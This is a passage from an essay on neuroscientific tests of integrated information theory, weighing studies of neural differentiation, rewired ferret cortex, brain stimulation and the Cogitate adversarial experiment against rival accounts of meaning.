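The film was the simplest of the three stimuli by this measure, yet it evoked the most varied activity. The order was the same for all six people in the second analysis and for five of them in the first.

This follows from what cells in the visual system respond to. Suppose a cell responds to the average brightness of a patch of 10,000 pixels. If each pixel is black or white at random, about half the patch will be white in every frame, and the proportion will rarely stray from 50% by more than one percentage point. In a film, a bright pixel usually has bright neighbours, which is why films compress well. A dark coat may cover the whole patch at one moment and a bright wall at the next, so the average changes a lot. The noise changes far more pixels than the film does, but it hardly changes the cell's response. A cell that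 responds to faces will presumably stay quiet throughout the noise.

The scanner also averages neural activity, since each voxel contains many thousands of neurons. Boly and colleagues then smoothed the images further. Noise could therefore evoke a lot of varied activity in single cells that cancels out within a voxel.

This explanation makes no reference to experience. On the correspondence view, cortical activity corresponds to things like edges, faces and places, and a film contains a wider variety of them than noise does. Defenders of teleosemantics can add that evolution and learning tuned the brain to these things because they matter to us. IIT's proponents deserve some credit for deriving the prediction from their theory and testing it, but their rivals could easily have made the same prediction. Boly and colleagues had expected areas that respond to faces and places to distinguish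 the film from the noise, and they say that decoding could have confirmed this.

The comparison between the film and its scrambled version is more interesting, because the two have almost the same frames, and in a separate test no voxel differed in average activity between them. But scrambling disrupts events that unfold over many seconds, and some regions of the cortex respond to such events. On a computational account, these regions should behave differently when the story stops making sense.

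Boly and colleagues also estimated integrated information from the scans. On average, the estimate was only about 4% lower for noise than for the film. They call these estimates "extremely undersampled approximations" because they could test only a small fraction of the ways to divide the brain. The estimates also came from observing activity, whereas IIT requires interventions, so they could not confirm that the film triggered a larger cause-effect structure than noise did.

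### Asking people what they noticed

The researchers had assumed that the film meant more to the viewers than the noise did. That is a safe assumption, but asking the viewers would be a stronger test. In *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017) showed nine men 340 pictures in ten categories while recording electrical activity from 257 points on the scalp. Seven categories were natural, such as animals, cars and food. The other three were coloured noise, photographs scrambled into blurry textures, and piles of overlapping discs with some of the statistical properties of natural scenes. For each category, they measured how much the responses to its pictures differed from one another.

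Across the group as a whole, the responses differed more within the natural categories than within the artificial ones. This effect was statistically significant in six of the nine men individually. It was significant in all nine when the researchers looked only at a region towards the back of the head, but they had chosen that region because the group's effect was especially clear there. Differences in brightness and contrast between the pictures also predicted how varied the responses were, but the distinction between natural and artificial pictures still mattered after allowing for these.

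At the end, the men rated how distinct the pictures in each category were, once for simple features, such as hair colour in pictures of people, and once for more abstract ones, such as age. The second rating predicted how varied the brain responses were even after Mensen and colleagues had controlled for the first. This connects the measure with what people noticed, but telling pictures apart is a minimal kind of meaning. Familiarity ratings made no detectable difference. This shows that the measure can miss much of a picture's meaning, but it isn't evidence against IIT, since a set of familiar pictures need not be more varied than a set of unfamiliar ones.

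In a second EEG study, published in 2018, Mensen and colleagues found that brain activity tended to be more varied during video clips that viewers rated as more meaningful. These ratings are closer to what IIT is about. But people also pay more attention to clips they find meaningful, and attention changes how the brain responds. Someone who thinks meaning lies in the brain's computations would also expect this correlation.

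Boly and colleagues suggest using differentiation to test whether someone understands a foreign language, even if the person will not say. This might work well, because listeners can hear the same recording and differ in how much they understand. But success wouldn't favour IIT over its rivals, because learning a language changes the connections in a person's brain and also changes what the brain's activity corresponds to, what its states have the function of indicating and what the person can infer from a sentence.

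### Single cells in mice

Scalp electrodes and brain scans combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons*, instead used a microscope to record from individual cells in nine mice that had been genetically modified so that their neurons glowed when active. The mice watched twelve 30-second clips, ten times each. The researchers mainly compared two natural clips, with scenes such as a snake, an approaching cat and a run through undergrowth, with three scrambled versions that had almost the same mixture of light and dark at each scale.

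The researchers divided each clip into 30 one-second periods and described the activity in each period by how strongly every cell's signal fluctuated at different frequencies. They then compared all 435 possible pairs of periods. The differentiation of the response was

median distance between two periods / √(number of cells).

Dividing by the square root keeps the score from rising just because the microscope captured more cells. If the cells repeated exactly the same pattern every second, the score would be zero, however active they were.

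Mayner and colleagues recorded from three layers of the cortex in each of five visual areas. The natural clips evoked significantly more varied activity than the scrambled ones in all six sessions recorded from layer 2/3, near the surface, of areas AL and AM. Elsewhere, this happened in only three of 38 sessions. But a decoder could distinguish natural clips from scrambled ones using the activity of most layers and areas.

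Mayner and colleagues conclude that differentiation is better than decoding for identifying which cells contribute to perception. They call differentiation an "intrinsic" measure because it is calculated without reference to the stimulus. It does seem to detect something the decoder missed. But an experimenter still chooses the cells, the length of the periods and the clips to compare, and a measure that leaves out the stimulus need not show what activity means to the animal. For example, someone's heartbeat might also vary more during a thriller than during television noise, but that by itself would not show that the heartbeat means anything to them.

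They also offer an explanation of the result that a computational theorist could accept, because it doesn't refer to what the mouse experiences. Cells in layer 2/3 may compare signals from the eyes with predictions from other parts of the brain, and fire when the two disagree. Natural scenes contain objects and events that are hard to predict, so they would produce more of these mismatches and therefore more varied activity.

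Gandhi, Mayner and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of neurophysiological differentiation across mouse visual brain areas and timescales*, analysed electrode recordings from 58 mice. They ranked the stimuli by how meaningful they thought each would be to a mouse, with a grey screen at the bottom, then flashes, striped gratings and natural films. In the visual cortex as a whole, films evoked more varied activity than gratings, although the gratings were the more varied stimulus by the same measure.

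The details do not agree well with the earlier study. AM was one of two areas in which films did not evoke more varied activity than gratings. In Gandhi and colleagues' analysis of individual layers, activity in layers 4 and 5 broadly followed their ranking, but activity in layer 2/3 often did not. These disagreements make it hard to use differentiation to locate the cells behind an experience, although they are not a failed replication, because the two studies used different recording methods and different artificial stimuli. The results also depended on the timescale. With periods of 300 milliseconds, differentiation followed the presumed meaningfulness of the stimuli in most areas, but with periods of 30 milliseconds it followed how varied the stimuli were.

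Mice can't report what a film means to them, so Gandhi and colleagues also used recordings from 24 mice that had learned to lick a spout when a picture changed. Activity across the visual cortex was more varied in the 300 milliseconds after a change the mice detected than after one they missed, though this difference usually didn't appear within any single area. The mice probably did see more of the changes they responded to, but they may also have been more alert on those trials, and they were about to lick, which could also explain the difference.

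All these studies support the modest claim that brains respond to the structure in natural scenes, not just to how much the pixels change. But differentiation, like matching, gives little information about *which* meanings a stimulus triggers. To distinguish between the accounts, we need cases where the brain's inputs change without its internal organisation changing, or the reverse.

### Ferrets with rerouted vision

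Mriganka Sur and his collaborators developed a way to send signals from a ferret's eye to its auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. In newborn ferrets, they removed some of the optic nerve's usual targets and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so light could affect the auditory cortex.

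Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that many cells in the rewired cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, about as selectively as cells in ordinary visual cortex. Cells that preferred the same angle formed clusters, as they do in visual cortex, though the overall map was less orderly. Connections running sideways through the rewired cortex were patchier and more regularly spaced than in normal auditory cortex, but less so than in visual cortex.

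Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested what ferrets could do with this arrangement. The researchers had rewired only one side of each animal's brain. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the light where the normal side of the brain would process it. When they then showed a light that only the rewired side could process, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The animals could also tell apart gratings with stripes of different widths, although they needed wider stripes than they did with normal vision.

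The ferrets therefore treated the light as a light, but they could not say whether it *looked* like one. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), Susan Hurley and Alva Noë asked what happens to experience when an area of cortex receives a new kind of input. The experience may change to match the input, which they call deference, or it may keep its earlier character, which they call dominance. They interpret the ferrets as a case of deference. Their example of dominance is people who have lost an arm and feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Signals from the face have apparently spread into cortex that used to receive signals from the hand, but the cortex still produces the feeling of a hand.

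The correspondence view predicts that the ferrets would see the light, because activity in their rewired cortex now corresponds to light. A theory based on learned functions predicts the same. If the ferrets did see it, a theory that considered only evolutionary history would have more trouble explaining why, since ferrets' ancestors passed on their auditory cortex because it helped them hear.

IIT's proponents can explain why, in the ferrets, an area that evolved for hearing apparently came to support vision when its input changed. According to IIT, the meaning of activity depends on connections, not on where in the brain the activity occurs or what that area evolved to do, and the connections in this area had become more like those of a visual cortex. Proponents can therefore say that the new input changed the experience only by changing the structure that produces it. They can explain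 the phantom hand in a similar way if an adult's cortex receives the new signals without reorganising enough to change how they feel.

The phantom hand is harder for a simple correspondence view to explain. On that view, neural activity means whatever it currently corresponds to. If activity in the hand area now occurs when something touches the person's face, the person should feel a touch only on the face. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the area still has the function of indicating touches on the hand, so the feeling of a touch on the missing hand is an error.

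Hurley and Noë think an experience has the character of seeing because the animal has learned how its own movements affect its sensations. When a ferret turns its head, the movement changes the signals from a light in a way typical of vision, not hearing, whichever part of the brain receives them. IIT's proponents can reply that this learning matters only because it changes connections in the brain.

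A better test would change the input and the connections at different times. Suppose that surgeons could reroute signals from the eye to the auditory cortex of an adult who could describe the experience. If the person heard light as sound at first and began to see it only as the connections changed, that would fit IIT well. If the person saw light before the cortex had time to reorganise, that would count strongly against IIT. The ferrets can't provide this test because their brains developed with the new input from the start, and they can't describe their experience.

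### Experiences without a matching object

Electrical stimulation of the cortex avoids some of these problems because it bypasses the senses, and the person can often report what happens. Brindley and Lewin described an early case in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (1968). They implanted 80 electrodes over the visual cortex of a 52-year-old woman who had become blind. When they sent a current through an electrode, she typically saw a small spot of light. Its position in her visual field depended on which electrode they used.

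Stimulation can also produce more complicated experiences. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, studied a man who had electrodes in his brain as part of treatment for epilepsy. When they stimulated an area that responded strongly to faces, he saw parts of a face on whatever he was looking at, including a box and a ball. Stimulating a nearby area that responded to colours made him see rainbows.

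There was no spot of light in front of the woman and no face on the box. These cases refute any theory on which an experience can present only what is actually there, but serious versions of the correspondence view do not have that restriction. On those versions, the activity in the man's face area could still mean "face" when a current caused it, because such activity had normally accompanied faces. Teleosemantics can also explain the case, because an area with the function of indicating faces can produce a false signal. According to IIT, the current put the man's brain into a state with roughly the structure that seeing a face would have triggered.

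Stimulating the visual cortex of people who have been blind since early life is more informative. Ptito, Fumal and colleagues found in 2008 that magnetic pulses over this area made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers, but had no such effect on sighted people. The cortex's position in the brain does not seem to be enough to make it produce visual experience. But years of reading by touch had probably changed both the cortex's connections and what its activity corresponded to, so the result is consistent with both IIT and its rivals, as the ferret results are.

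Brain stimulation experiments show that people can have experiences with specific content without the usual chain of causes from the world. This fits IIT's claim that stimuli trigger meanings instead of delivering them. The experiments do not show that the meanings would have been the same without the person's history, because every participant, unlike Swampman, has had one.

### Disabling neurons that are already silent

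According to IIT, disabling neurons that are already silent can change an experience. Many other theories explain experience by the signals that neurons actually send, so they imply that disabling silent neurons would not change it. Testing these predictions could help evaluate IIT, but the ideal version of the experiment has a problem.

Suppose a woman is looking at a plain grey screen, and some cells in her visual cortex are silent because the screen has no lines on it. A drug then disables those cells for one second and has no other effect.

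1. The cells would not have fired during that second anyway.
2. So every other cell receives the same signals as it would have received without the drug.
3. So the rest of her brain does what it would have done, apart from any random variation.
4. So she gives the same description of the screen as she would have given without the drug.

According to IIT, her experience may have changed, perhaps because the middle of the screen no longer feels extended in quite the same way. But she can't tell anyone about the change, and if memory depends on what her neurons did, she can't remember it later either. Her report in the perfect experiment would therefore be unchanged whether IIT was true or false. The unfolding argument raises the same problem, but here it arises within one ordinary brain.

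A realistic experiment would be harder to interpret. Neurons in a waking brain are seldom completely silent, so disabling them for several seconds would prevent at least a few pulses. If the woman then said that the screen looked different, the missing pulses might explain why, and every account allows that preventing neurons from firing can change experience. The method of disabling the cells might also affect their neighbours.

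An international collaboration called INTREPID, which includes proponents of IIT and of theories that treat perception as prediction, set out to investigate the difference between inactive and disabled neurons. Such an experiment could still be worthwhile. If IIT's proponents predict a certain change in behaviour and it doesn't occur, they can't easily explain the failure by saying that behaviour is a poor guide to experience. But if the change does occur, they will need to explain how neurons that sent no signals could have affected behaviour.

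### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) is the largest direct comparison between IIT and a rival theory of consciousness. The rival, global workspace theory, gives the prefrontal cortex an important role in broadcasting representations across the brain. Proponents of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments.

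The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and was easy to see. The researchers used functional MRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head and, in some people with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder find what the person sees? | At the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal activity should not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Prefrontal activity revealed the category of a picture but not which way it faced, and adding it did not improve decoding |
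| How long does the relevant activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back tracked the picture's duration; the second burst was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Brief synchrony between front and back, but no sustained synchrony at the back |

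Neither theory did very well. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT because its proponents had agreed that the theory predicted synchrony. They could reply that the recordings missed the relevant cells, since electrodes inside the skull cover only a small part of the cortex. Synchrony is also an imperfect sign of causal influence, since a shared input can produce it and two areas can influence each other without it. Its absence is therefore weaker evidence against IIT, but finding it would also have been weak evidence for the theory.

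The successful predictions also fit accounts of meaning other than IIT's. We would expect the activity to last as long as a face is visible if it corresponds to the face, or if it has the function of indicating the face. The decoding results do not show what made the activity mean "face" to the person looking at it.

Even if all of global workspace theory's predictions had succeeded, that question would have remained unanswered, because the theory assumes that the representation is about a face. IIT's account of meaning would have become less plausible, but the results would not have shown whether meaning depends on correspondence, biological function or computation.
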